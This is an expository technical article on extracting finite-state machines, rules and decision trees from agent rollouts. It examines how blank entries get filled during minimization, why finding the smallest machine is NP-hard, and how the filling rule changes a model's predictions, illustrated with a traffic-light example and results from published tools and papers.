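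Under the minimized rule, the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim, unless ground robot 1 detects both the fire and the obstacle. This rule holds for 98,304 combinations, of which at most 63 were in the data. The method must have treated unrecorded combinations as free to take either value, because counting them as "no rescue" would have excluded them from the rule. Some are true don't-cares because they cannot occur, since a robot can detect only what is in a neighboring cell of the grid. Others may be possible situations that the sampled runs missed.

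The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, which requires the drone and a ground robot to work together. They appear in the answer because the algorithm could use a coincidence in the data. For the rule to fit, ground robot 1 must have detected both in every recorded state where the drone detected the victim but did not attempt a rescue.

Boggess and colleagues solved this by specifying in advance which robots and features matter for each task. For the rescue, they kept two features for each of the three robots, which leaves 64 combinations. Their method produces rules such as "the drone rescues the victim when the drone and either ground robot detect it". The improvement comes from task knowledge that the runs alone do not provide.

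In a study with 116 participants, people answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with these explanations and 2.3 with those of the adapted method. In a sample question, participants see a map and have to say what a robot does there "based on the explanation". The scores therefore show that people could apply the rules, but not that the rules hold in states the sampled runs missed.

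"Why not" questions leave even more combinations free. The method looks for a rule that covers the one state in the question and excludes the recorded states in which the agents take the action. It ignores the other recorded states in which they don't take it. Suppose someone asks why the vehicle does not stop at a red light after a depot sign. The rule has to separate that case only from the red light after a city sign, where the vehicle does stop. Either "because it has passed a depot sign" or "because it has not passed a city sign" is enough, and each uses a single feature. For a red light before any sign, however, the first answer suggests that the vehicle will stop and the second suggests that it won't.

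Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address a different uncertainty, which concerns the order of tasks. Their agents act separately, so the recorded runs may not establish which of two tasks came first. The explanations use "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the rest, as in "task B may need to be completed". But the method again uses Quine–McCluskey to find a formula that only has to separate the recorded cases. A "must" can therefore appear only because the simulated runs contained no counterexample, and "may" does not indicate which combinations never occurred in those runs.

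### Decision trees built from controllers

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a state and ends in an action. Every state reaches some action, so the tree fills every unlisted case without an explicit list of don't-cares. The traffic-light data again allow two answers for a red light before any sign. If the tree first tests whether the light is red, two recorded cases remain, one after each kind of sign. Testing for the city sign or for the depot sign separates them equally well, so an arbitrary tie-break in the software decides which action the tree gives in the unlisted case.

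*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that builds decision trees from controllers, which are policies that other programs compute from a mathematical model of a system. The tool keeps splitting the states listed in the controller until all the states at each leaf share an action. By the paper's definition, a tree represents a controller precisely if it gives the right action for every listed state. An unlisted state gets the action of whichever leaf it reaches, and the definition places no condition on that action.

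In one example, a controller keeps ten rooms within a range of temperatures with heaters in two of them. Its table lists 26,244 states, and the tool reduced the table to a tree with three questions. Many of the states allow more than one safe action, and the tool can choose whichever gives the smaller tree. When the actions were chosen beforehand by a simple rule, the tree had 2,703 questions.

As long as the model of the building is accurate, the controller keeps the temperatures in the listed range, so the unlisted states are don't-cares here. Ashok and colleagues point out that the small tree needs temperature sensors in only two rooms instead of ten. But with those two sensors, the controller cannot detect that another room has left the range, and the tree's outputs are no longer guaranteed once that happens.

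In *dtControl 2.0* (2021), Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues add controllers from Storm, a program that analyzes probabilistic models. Storm removes unreachable states before it exports the table, so the missing rows are don't-cares within the model. The researchers note that their trees do not generalize the way decision trees in machine learning usually do. This is true for the listed states, where the tree gives either exactly the permitted actions or a subset of them. In a table built from rollouts, missing rows could also be don't-knows.

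The same paper shows that choosing a tree by size can change the behavior it describes. A cruise-control table with about 300,000 lines permits several safe actions in many states. The tool reduced it to a tree with three nodes that only slows the car to its minimum speed, which is safe but defeats the secondary aim of staying close to the car in front. A tree with 11 nodes, which uses equations of motion supplied by the researchers, keeps all the permitted actions. The smaller tree is a valid control program, but it would be a misleading description of the original controller because it omits the option of driving faster.

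*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies dtControl to controllers with memory. Its example is a mouse that moves through a maze and can observe only the walls around it and a few other facts. The controller has two memory states, each with one tree for choosing actions and another for choosing the next memory state. An observation consists of seven yes-or-no values, which allow 128 combinations, but only seven of these occur in this maze (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable Finite-Memory Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

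In the starting memory state, the action tree chooses "left" if the mouse can go left, and "up" if it can go down but not left. In the upper left corner, where the mouse can go only right or down, this tree would send it up into a wall. The original table has no entry for the corner in that memory state. When the mouse reaches the corner, the controller switches to its other memory state, whose tree chooses "right". The mistaken "up" is harmless, but a reader must check the tree that switches between memory states to confirm this.

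## Why the smallest machine is hard to find

An analyst can minimize the traffic-light table by hand, but nobody knows a method that works quickly on every large table with blanks. Pfleeger (1973) proved in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* that deciding whether such a table can be reduced to k states is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, here by running the small machine alongside the table, but finding a solution may be much harder. An algorithm that solved one NP-complete problem in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

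Pfleeger proved that the question is NP-complete for two methods. The first fills the blanks in place and then merges the states that have become equivalent, so each original state belongs to exactly one merged state. The second splits states, so an original state can belong to several merged states, as S0 does if all three maximal sets of the traffic-light table stay whole. Splitting sometimes gives a smaller machine.

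### From coloring a graph to minimizing a table

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. A coloring gives every vertex a color so that the two ends of each edge have different colors. Deciding whether K colors are enough is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

We can turn any coloring problem into a table with blanks. The construction is simplest for a Mealy machine, in which the action depends on both the state and the current observation. Each vertex becomes a state and each edge becomes an observation. In an edge's column, only its two endpoints have entries, and their actions differ. The machine always stays in the same state. A triangle with the vertices A, B and C gives this table:

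| State | AB | BC | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | blank | stop |
| B | stop | go | blank |
| C | blank | stop | go |

Two states conflict only if an edge joins them, and merging two states never forces another merger because the state never changes. A merged state is therefore a set of vertices that can share a color, and the smallest machine has as many states as the graph needs colors. Splitting a vertex across several merged states doesn't help, because we can drop it from all but one of them. So a fast method for minimizing tables would also give us a fast method for coloring graphs.

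In the triangle, every pair of states conflicts, so the machine needs three states. A cycle of five vertices also needs three, though the reason is less obvious.

| State | AB | BC | CD | DE | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | blank | blank | blank | stop |
| B | stop | go | blank | blank | blank |
| C | blank | stop | go | blank | blank |
| D | blank | blank | stop | go | blank |
| E | blank | blank | blank | stop | go |

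These five states must be merged into at least three, even though no three of them all conflict with each other. With only two colors, if A gets the first, B must get the second, C the first and D the second. E conflicts with both A and D, so it can't get either color. With three colors, one solution is {A, C}, {B, D} and {E}. The argument is short for a cycle, but on large graphs every known method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

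The cycle has five such groupings, each leaving a different vertex alone, and they fill in the blanks differently. For example, the table has no entry for state A and observation CD. Two of the groupings merge A with C, which makes the machine go in that case, and two merge A with D, which makes it stop. The fifth leaves A alone, so the entry stays blank.

Minimization is easy once the table is full. John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm groups states by their outputs, then keeps splitting any group whose members lead to different groups on the same observation. The table determines every split, so there are no choices to make. For a fixed set of observations, the running time grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states.

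If the blanks are filled before minimizing, the hard part is choosing the entries. If the state still never changes, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to fill the 15 blanks in the cycle's table with "go" and "stop". Hopcroft's algorithm would quickly minimize any of these tables, but only 160 of them shrink to three states.

### Searching for a machine that fits the runs

An analyst could also skip the table and look for the smallest machine that reproduces the recorded runs. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that a problem of this kind is NP-hard. The task is to find the smallest automaton that correctly labels a given set of strings of symbols, each marked "accept" or "reject". Gold's machines were strictly a variant of Mealy machines, as Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) note in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string...*, but researchers often cited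 him for ordinary automata with only two input symbols. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2024) gave a new proof for that case in *Learning from positive and negative examples*.

Dana Angluin showed that it is NP-hard to decide even whether two states are enough, if the number of input symbols can grow. *Exact complexity of problems of incompletely specified automata* (Creignou, 1996) proves that reducing a table with one start state takes polynomial time if the numbers of states and symbols are both fixed. The number of possible machines is then fixed too, so a program can try them all. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible transition tables with three states and four observations, but 10¹⁰⁰ with ten states and ten observations, so a polynomial-time method can still be useless in practice.

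Even a fairly small machine is hard to guarantee. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1989) proves this for machines built from labeled strings, assuming P ≠ NP. No polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to stay within the square of the smallest possible size, the cube, or any other fixed power. For example, staying within the cube would allow 8,000 states where 20 are enough, but no such algorithm can guarantee even that in general. The result holds with only two input symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input.

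In 2014, Parinya Chalermsook and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the sample size and ε is any constant above zero. A machine that memorizes the sample is already within a factor proportional to n, so in the worst case a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee little improvement over memorization.

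Rollouts contain more information than Gold's strings because they record an action after every step, and more labels can make the smallest machine easy to find. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin gave a polynomial-time algorithm for data that label every string up to some length. But Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of those strings is missing.

Recording every step of the available runs doesn't make the smallest machine easy to find either. Chenyi Zhang proved this in 2020 with a version of the coloring construction that uses two-step runs. The first observation is a vertex and the second is one of its edges. The action after the first step is always the same, but the action after the second depends on which end of the edge the run started from. The smallest Moore machine then has one state for each color, plus a start state. For the triangle,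 there are six runs and the smallest machine has four states.

Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem stays NP-complete for a single run with two observations and two actions, for both Moore and Mealy machines. A deterministic game with a fixed start gives an analyst only one run. The proof joins many short runs into one long run and puts a long block of zeros before each. A machine within the size limit has room for only one chain of states that can count such a block, so every block resets it to the same state before the next short run.

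Dumitru and colleagues also ruled out any polynomial approximation when there are several runs, again assuming P ≠ NP. For a single run, it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can always get close to the smallest machine. Their single-run examples cannot settle this, because each has a consistent machine less than twice the smallest size.

### The same difficulty with rules

Finding the shortest rule for a list of recorded cases is also NP-hard, and graph coloring again gives a short proof. Each vertex of a graph gets its own yes-or-no feature and a recorded "stop" case in which only that feature is "no". Each edge gets a recorded "go" case in which only the features of its two endpoints are "no".

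Suppose one pattern in a rule for stopping covers the "stop" cases of two vertices that share an edge. Those cases differ in both vertices' features, so the pattern cannot test either one, and it wrongly covers the edge's "go" case too. In a correct rule, each pattern can therefore cover only vertices that could share a color, and the minimum number of patterns equals the minimum number of colors.

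For the triangle, the recorded "stop" cases are 011, 101 and 110, and the "go" cases are 001, 010 and 100. The rule needs the three patterns 11–, 1–1 and –11, which together mean "stop if at least two features are present". The proof assumes that the number of features can grow and that the input lists only recorded cases. A list of every possible combination would double in length with each added feature.

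### What minimization software achieves

These results concern the worst case, and programs often do much better on the tables engineers use. The traditional exact method lists the compatible sets and then looks for the smallest closed cover, but the list can be enormous. Moreira, Pighizzini and Reis, in *Optimal State Reductions of Automata with Partially Specified Behaviors*, cite a theorem that a graph with n vertices can have up to 3^(n/3) maximal sets of this kind when n is a multiple of three. Ten separate copies of the triangle's table, with 30 states in total, reach this limit. Any choice of one state from each copy is a maximal compatible set, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets.

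STAMINA, a program that June-Kyung Rho and colleagues described in 1994, has an exact mode and several heuristic modes, which look for a small machine without guaranteeing the smallest. Higuchi and Matsunaga (1996), in *A Fast State Reduction Algorithm for Incompletely Specified Finite State Machines*, compared its heuristics with their own program, SLIM. SLIM starts with all the maximal compatible sets, which always form a closed cover. It then repeatedly removes states that a set does not need, deletes redundant sets and merges what it can. If there are too many sets to list, it stores them in a compressed form. Some of the results, with times on a 1990s workstation, were:

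| Table | Original states | States with SLIM | States with STAMINA's best heuristic | SLIM time | STAMINA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ex2 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 0.14 s | 15.47 s |
| ifsm2 | 48 | 9 | 9 | 0.24 s | 862 s |
| th.55 | 55 | 13 | 24 | 8.72 s | 5.88 s |
| pe-send-ifc.fc | 70 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 s | 1.93 s |
| rubin2250 | 2,250 | 3 | failed | 199 s | failed |

The number of states in a table is a poor guide to how hard it is to minimize. STAMINA's exact mode needed 2,484 seconds (about 41 minutes) for the 19 states of ex2, while SLIM reduced a table with 2,250 states in just over three minutes. The heuristics also produced machines of different sizes. For th.55, one returned 13 states and the other 24. A reader who saw only the larger machine might conclude that the system needed nearly twice as much memory as it did.

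Newer exact programs hand the search to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. Saarland University's *MeMin*, which Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke introduced in 2015, works in three steps:

1. Find a set of states that all conflict with each other. Its size is a lower bound on the number of states in any solution.
2. Ask the SAT solver whether a closed cover with that many sets exists.
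3. If the answer is no, add one to the number and ask again.

For the five-vertex cycle, the largest set in step 1 has two states, so the solver would have to rule out a solution with two merged states before it found one with three. On some hard benchmarks, MeMin was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact programs.

Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) found in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* that MeMin solved every table in two older benchmark collections in less than a second, so they added larger tables from a competition in which programs design controllers from logical specifications. With a limit of 30 minutes per table, MeMin ran out of time on 10 of 644, and their own SAT-based program solved them all. MeMin's median time on the tables it solved was 0.28 milliseconds, but its average was about 240 milliseconds because a few tables took far longer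 than the rest.

A faster heuristic found a machine of the smallest size at least half the time on 314 tables that had room for reduction. But its machines were on average 2.1 times the smallest size, so it was far off on some tables.

The ranking of exact programs also depends on their implementation. In the 2022 tests, the new SAT-based program was faster than MeMin on 457 of the 644 tables. Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *The Mealy-Machine Reduction Functions of Spot*, using a public release that stored the machines differently. That release was faster than MeMin on only 290 tables.

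Most of these benchmarks come from circuit design and controller specifications, where a blank usually means the designer can choose any value. Tables built from rollouts may have different patterns of blanks, so the running times may not apply to them.

### How the order of merging affects the result

A program that merges states one pair at a time can get stuck with far more states than the smallest machine has. Suppose a table has 100 states in 50 pairs, each with a left and a right state. Each left state conflicts with every right state except its partner, and there are no other conflicts. Merging all the left states and all the right states gives a machine with two states. If the program merges each left state with its partner instead, it gets stuck at 50 states, because the left state of each pair conflicts with the right state of every other pair.

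The order can also change a machine's predictions without changing its size. Suppose a program goes through the traffic-light table from top to bottom and merges the first compatible pair it finds. It merges S0 with S1 and produces the city-default machine, which stops at a red light before any sign. Now suppose the analyst had numbered the states in the order the rollouts reached them, and the rollout in the first file on disk happened to pass a depot sign. S1 would then be the depot state, and the same program would produce the depot-default machine, which drives through that light.

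More sophisticated heuristics also have to make such choices. SLIM gives priority to compatible sets that cover many remaining states and force few other mergers. Renkin and colleagues explain their heuristic with an example in which three of seven states could be replaced by either of two others. These choices help make the machine small, but they are not based on evidence about what happens in the blanks.

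An analyst can detect some of these effects by shuffling the order of the states, running the program again and comparing the predictions. If the machines disagree about a red light before any sign, the prediction depends on the program's choices. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the program may favor the same kind of merger every time. With an exact SAT-based program, the analyst can run a stricter test by adding the condition that the vehicle drives through that light and searching again for a machine with three states. The solver would find the depot-default machine, which proves that the smallest size does not determine what the vehicle does at that light.

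### What an exact solution would leave open

Even a program that always found a smallest machine instantly would not reveal what the policy does in the blanks, because a table can have many smallest machines. For example, the ten copies of the triangle's table are easy to minimize, since the analyst only has to put one state from each copy into each of three merged states. But there are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 ways to do this, and each gives a different three-state machine. Moreira and colleagues give a smaller example, a four-state automaton with two different smallest versions of two states each.

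The policy may not correspond to any of these machines, since a neural network need not use as few states as possible. For example, the driver who runs the first red light and stops at the next needs a fourth state.

The lower bound on the number of states has better support, because conflicts between states come only from filled cells. A machine found by a heuristic shows only that its number of states is enough. To claim that an agent's recorded behavior needs exactly three states, an analyst needs a three-state machine and a proof that two states are too few.

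Despite the hardness results, an algorithm can still recover a machine from suitable runs. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, present MooreMI, a state-merging algorithm that doesn't search for the smallest machine. They prove that it recovers a machine equivalent to the source if the runs include a characteristic sample. Such a sample covers every state of the source and every input in each state, and includes continuations that distinguish the states.

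This guarantee assumes that the source is a finite Moore machine and that the runs fill every cell of its table. Rollouts of a policy often cannot meet the second condition, because the environment determines which observations follow which. For the traffic-light agent, a characteristic sample would have to include a run with a red light before any sign, and more computing time cannot produce that run.

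## Ways of filling the blanks and what each does to accuracy

An analyst who needs a complete model but cannot record the missing runs must choose a rule for filling the blanks. This table applies the common rules to the blank cell for S0 and red, where the traffic-light agent is at a red light before any sign.

| Rule | Result at the red light | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No transition | no prediction | Do the rollouts cover this situation? |
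| Uniform guess over the states | stops with probability 1/4 | How does a simulation continue if no state is favored? |
| Nearest state | stops if S1 counts as nearest, drives on if S2 does | What does the agent do in the most similar recorded case? |
| Distance-weighted states | stops with probability of about 17 percent | What does it do on average in similar cases? |
| Usual action for the observation | stops with probability 2/3 | What is a sensible default for a controller? |
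| Smallest machine | stops or drives on, depending on the merger | What is the simplest controller that fits the data? |
| Penalized halt state | the run ends and counts as a failure | How badly could the agent do? |
| Optimistic value | the run counts as the best possible outcome | What is worth trying next? |

Every row uses the same rollouts, but the chance of stopping ranges from zero to one. The uniform guess gives 1/4 because one of the four states has the action "stop". The usual-action rule gives 2/3 because two of the three recorded entries for a red light lead to stopping. That rule supplies only an action, so the analyst must still choose a next state.

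### Copying from similar states

Blanks are especially common in models of networks that read text, because each word is a separate observation and most words are rare. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, estimate how common they are. By Zipf's law, the i-th most frequent word in a text occurs in proportion to 1/i. If the text has N words in total and m different ones, the i-th word occurs about N/(i ln m) times. Setting i = m/2 gives the count for a word in the middle of the ranking:

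median count ≈ 2N / (m ln m)

The collection of news titles has 205,927 words in total and 20,317 different ones, so the median word occurs about twice. The extracted model for it has 40 states besides the start state. A word that occurs twice can have recorded transitions from at most two of those 40 states, so at least 95 percent of its entries are blank.

The model is a weighted automaton, which gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single next state. Each word σ has a matrix E_σ whose entry E_σ[i, j] is the probability of moving from state i to state j on that word. If the word never occurred in state i, the whole row i is missing. Wei and colleagues fill it with

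E_σ[i, j] = β · (Σₖ e^(−M[i,k]) T_σ[k, j]) / (Σₗ Σₖ e^(−M[i,k]) T_σ[k, l]) + (1 − β) · δᵢⱼ

Here T_σ[k, j] counts the recorded moves from state k to state j on the word, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Each state groups moments at which the network gave similar probabilities to the possible labels, and M[i, k] is the distance between the average probabilities of states i and k. With probability β the automaton uses moves recorded from other states, giving more weight to closer states, and with probability 1 − β it stays where it is.

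In their three-state example, the word took state 1 to itself once and to state 2 three times. It took state 2 to state 1 once and to itself once. It never occurred in state 3. State 3 is closer to state 1 than to state 2, so state 1's counts get twice the weight of state 2's. The weighted count is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for moving to state 1 and 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 for moving to state 2, so imitation gives probabilities of 30 and 70 percent. With β = 0.5, the filled row is 15 percent for state 1, 35 percent for state 2 and 50 percent for staying in state 3.

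The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones on two networks. One network sorted news titles into seven categories, and the other classified Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the share of test texts that the automaton and the network labeled the same way.

| Filling rule | News titles | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| Null (all zeros) | 26% | 57% |
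| Uniform | 60% | 86% |
| Distance-weighted, β = 0.3 | 80% | 91% |

Null filling does badly because probability that reaches a missing row disappears, and most texts end up with zero weight for every label. Half of the comments were toxic, so 57 percent accuracy is not much better than guessing. An analyst who does not need a label for every text can leave the blanks unfilled and report missing predictions separately, which avoids false predictions from the blanks.

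In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Wei, Zhang and colleagues found that null and uniform filling became less accurate as the number of states rose from 10 to 50, a change that spreads the same text over more rows. Distance-weighted filling beat uniform filling when β was below about 0.7 and did best below about 0.5. At β = 0.3, the automaton stays in its current state 70 percent of the time when it reaches a missing row, so much of the gain may come from assuming that an unrecorded word changes nothing. That assumption is reasonable for news titles, where many words reveal little about the topic, but it would be a poor one for a driving policy that sees a red light.

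The researchers also made the automaton more likely to stay in its current state on every word, including words with recorded transitions. In the three-state example, this changes the recorded row for state 1 from 25 and 75 percent to 40 and 60 percent. Agreement rose to 82 and 92 percent, but the automaton's probabilities moved further from the network's. An analyst who wants to know what the agent did would have to undo this step, because it overwrites recorded data.

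Agreement then rose to 84 and 94 percent when the researchers ran the network on copies of the training texts with some words replaced by synonyms or by a marker for an unknown word. This fills rows with the network's responses instead of guesses.

The test texts came from the same two collections as the training texts, so the figures apply to similar material. They also measure only whether the final label of each text matches. An automaton can have several wrongly filled rows and still reach the right label, so 80 percent agreement does not mean 80 percent of the filled rows were right.

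Measuring distance by output is riskier for an agent with memory. In the traffic-light table, S0, S1 and S2 all have the action "go", so the distance between any two of them is zero. But S1 and S2 respond to a red light in opposite ways, and the formula averages their responses. If the rollouts visited each of the three recorded cells for red equally often, the formula gives a 17 percent chance of stopping with β = 0.3 and a 50 percent chance with β = 0.9.

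The result also depends on how long the vehicle waited at lights. Suppose the rollouts visited the cell for S3 and red 50 times, because of long waits, and the other two cells 10 times each. The formula adds up raw counts, so with β = 0.3 the chance of stopping before any sign rises from 17 to 21 percent, even though long waits in the city are no evidence about what the vehicle does before it passes a sign.

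### Improving a controller or describing it

Bork and colleagues filled blanks for a different reason, to obtain better controllers. They started from strategies that the program Storm computed. Where Storm stops searching, the table has a don't-know entry and Storm falls back on a simple precomputed strategy. The researchers either kept this fallback or used one of two rules to replace the don't-know entries.

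With the usual-action rule, the controller picks an action at random, weighted by how many of its transitions already use that action for the same observation. If #(o) transitions have a known action for observation o, and #(o, a) of them use action a, the probability of a is #(o, a)/#(o). Each transition counts once, however rarely it is visited. The minimization rule turns each don't-know into a don't-care, and the program merges states again to get a smaller machine.

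In one benchmark, grid-avoid-4-01, a robot must reach a goal on a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. It starts at a random place and cannot tell where it is. Storm's strategy succeeds with probability 0.75. The usual-action rule raises this to 0.9, and minimization lowers it to 0.67. Results on other benchmarks vary widely.

| Benchmark | Measure | As given | Usual action | Minimization |
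|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid-avoid-4-01 | success probability | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| refuel-20 | success probability | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| problem-storm-extended | expected cost | 3,009 | 98 | 98 |
| maze-alex | expected cost | 8.77 | 22.2 | 7.09 |
| problem-storm-paynt-combined | expected cost | 8.98 | infinite | 7.67 |
| rocks-12 | expected cost | 38 | 38 | infinite |
| grid-large-10-5 | expected cost | 40.48 | infinite | infinite |

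An infinite expected cost here means the controller may never reach its goal. Some of the improvements came with very small controllers. On problem-storm-extended, minimization gave a controller with one state, while the usual-action version had 62 states and the same cost.

Bork and colleagues recommend producing all the versions and keeping the best. This is safe for them because they have a mathematical model of the environment and can calculate how well each version performs. A bad guess wastes only the time needed to reject it, usually less than a second.

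An analyst who wants to describe an existing agent cannot choose in this way, because the right entry is whatever the policy would actually do, even if that is a mistake. If the robot's real policy reaches its goal in 75 percent of runs, a completed model that reaches it in 90 percent is a worse description because it hides some of the failures. Matching the success rate is not enough either, since two controllers can fail equally often in different places.

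The usual-action rule also assumes that memory makes little difference, because it gives the same answer for an observation in every state where that entry is missing. In the traffic-light example, it predicts a 2/3 chance of stopping at a red light whether the vehicle has passed no signs or several, although in the recorded runs earlier signs determine how the vehicle responds.

### Pessimistic and optimistic entries

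Some methods fill blanks with values that are not meant as predictions. They are common in reinforcement learning, where a program often learns a model of the environment and then looks for a policy that does well in that model. The blanks in such a model are the pairs of state and action missing from the data.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, study offline learning, where a program has a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try anything new. Their method sends every unknown combination of state and action to an extra state called HALT. A run that enters HALT stays there and receives a penalty at each further step, so the program learns to avoid situations that its data do not cover. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the canonical method for penalizing a model's predictions outside the data.

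The penalty gives an approximate lower limit on how well a policy will do in reality. Let J be a policy's expected total reward in the real environment and Jₚ its total in the pessimistic model. The theorem of Kidambi and colleagues includes the inequality

Jₚ ≤ J + (2R / (1 − γ)) · d + (2γR / (1 − γ)²) · α

R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error in the model's starting conditions is d, and α is the largest error in the entries treated as known in the model. Both d and α are distances between probability distributions and range from 0 to 1.

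The limit is useful only if the known entries are very accurate. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total rewards lie between −100 and 100. If d = 0 and α = 0.001, the pessimistic total can still exceed the real one by 19.8.

In practice, the program cannot calculate α because the real environment is unknown. Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same data and treat a combination as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. This test can miss errors that all four networks share.

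The researchers tested the method on four simulated robots with five datasets each, and it had the best result in 12 of the 20 cases. They also tried planning in the learned model without any penalty, which leaves the networks' guesses in the blanks. This often worked as well as some older methods, but on three of the robots performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement. The researchers attribute the drop to overexploitation of the model. A program that searches for high rewards tends to find the places where the model wrongly predicts them, so even rare errors in filled entries can do harm.

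Other methods apply the penalty differently. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which strictly divides known from unknown, with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the run in a state with zero reward and no further penalty. This is pessimistic if the agent would otherwise have earned rewards, but it makes unknown states look attractive if every further step has a negative reward.

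An analyst can find out how badly an agent might do by sending every blank entry in the extracted model to a halt state and counting any route that reaches it as a failure. Suppose a vehicle drives 1,000 simulated routes, and 30 of them need a blank entry. If it completes 950 of the other 970 safely, the model's success rate is 95 percent. The real policy does at least as well on these routes if the entries that were not blank are correct. The result does not show whether the vehicle stops at a red light that comes before any sign.

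In *R-MAX*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) do the opposite for an agent that can experiment. The agent's model initially assumes that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, so the agent favors actions it has not tried and corrects the model from what it observes. They prove that it can reach a nearly optimal average reward in polynomial time. The optimistic entries are often false, and in a model that nobody will test further, those errors would remain.

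### What a small machine guarantees

There is a mathematical argument for choosing a small machine. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published it in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor", after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Suppose an analyst considers only machines with three states, four observations and two actions, and one of them reproduces 1,000 independent episodes exactly. The argument limits how often this machine can be wrong:

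1. Count the machines. The table has 12 cells with three possible entries each, and each of the three states has one of two actions. This gives 3¹² × 2³ = 4,251,528 machines with a fixed start state.
2. Call a machine bad if it gives at least one wrong action in more than a fraction ε of episodes. The chance that a particular bad machine matches all 1,000 episodes is at most (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than e^(−1000ε).
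3. Add up the chances for all the bad machines. The chance that any of them matches every episode is less than 4,251,528 × e^(−1000ε).
4. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives (ln 4,251,528 + ln 20)/1000 = (15.26 + 3.00)/1000, or about 1.8 percent.

With 95 percent confidence, every three-state machine that fits all 1,000 episodes errs on at most about 1.8 percent of similar episodes. The limit is weaker for larger machines because there are more of them. There are 10⁴⁰ × 2¹⁰ ten-state machines, so the same episodes give a limit of about 10 percent.

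The calculation assumes that the analyst chose three states before seeing the data. An analyst who accepts whatever number of states minimization produces has to divide the 5 percent risk among the possible numbers. Giving machines with k states a 1/2ᵏ share of that risk raises the three-state limit only slightly, to 2.0 percent.

The guarantee depends on the number of machines, and simplicity matters only because there are few simple machines. Any list of 4,251,528 machines drawn up before the recording would give the same limit, even if every machine on it had a thousand states. The argument therefore gives no reason to think the real policy is simple.

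It also provides no information about situations that the rollouts never produce. The machine's error rate is

error rate = Σ P(e) · w(e)

where the sum covers all possible episodes e. P(e) is the probability of the episode under the conditions of the recording, and w(e) is 1 if the machine gives a wrong action in it and 0 otherwise. If an episode cannot occur under those conditions, P(e) is zero and a mistake in it adds nothing. A machine could be wrong in every such episode and still have an error rate of zero.

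The two minimal machines for the traffic-light table illustrate this. Both have three states and match every rollout, so the 1.8 percent limit applies to both, however the analyst fills their remaining blanks. At a red light before any sign, the city-default machine stops and the depot-default machine drives on. If the policy always responds to such a light in the same way, one machine is wrong in every episode that contains one, so at most about 1.8 percent of episodes can contain such a light. The analyst still cannot tell from this limit which machine is right.

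Suppose the vehicle moves to a town where 20 percent of routes have a red light before the first sign. The two machines had the same guarantee before the move, but they disagree on all of those routes, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 10 percent of the town's routes.

### Guessing the rest of a truth table

*Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2020 programming contest that tested how well people can fill blanks when they know only a small part of a function. The organizers chose 100 functions with yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, such as one digit of a sum or a comparison of two groups of images. The ten teams received 6,400 training and 6,400 validation examples for each function and had to produce a circuit with no more than 5,000 gates. The organizers then tested each circuit on another 6,400 examples.

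The winning team averaged 88.69 percent accuracy with 2,518 gates per circuit. Another team reached 87.50 percent with about 1,168 gates, and a third reached 80.25 percent with only 140. The team with the lowest accuracy, 62.40 percent, used 356 gates. Rai and colleagues found no clear trend between size and accuracy across the teams. Choosing the best circuits from all the teams gave 91 percent with an average of 1,141 gates, or 89.9 percent with 537.

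Small circuits can therefore generalize well, but small size alone is not enough. *OPTDTALS* (2024) reports that exact synthesis, which fits every example in the same training tables, gave very large circuits that overfitted, meaning they matched the training examples much better than new ones.

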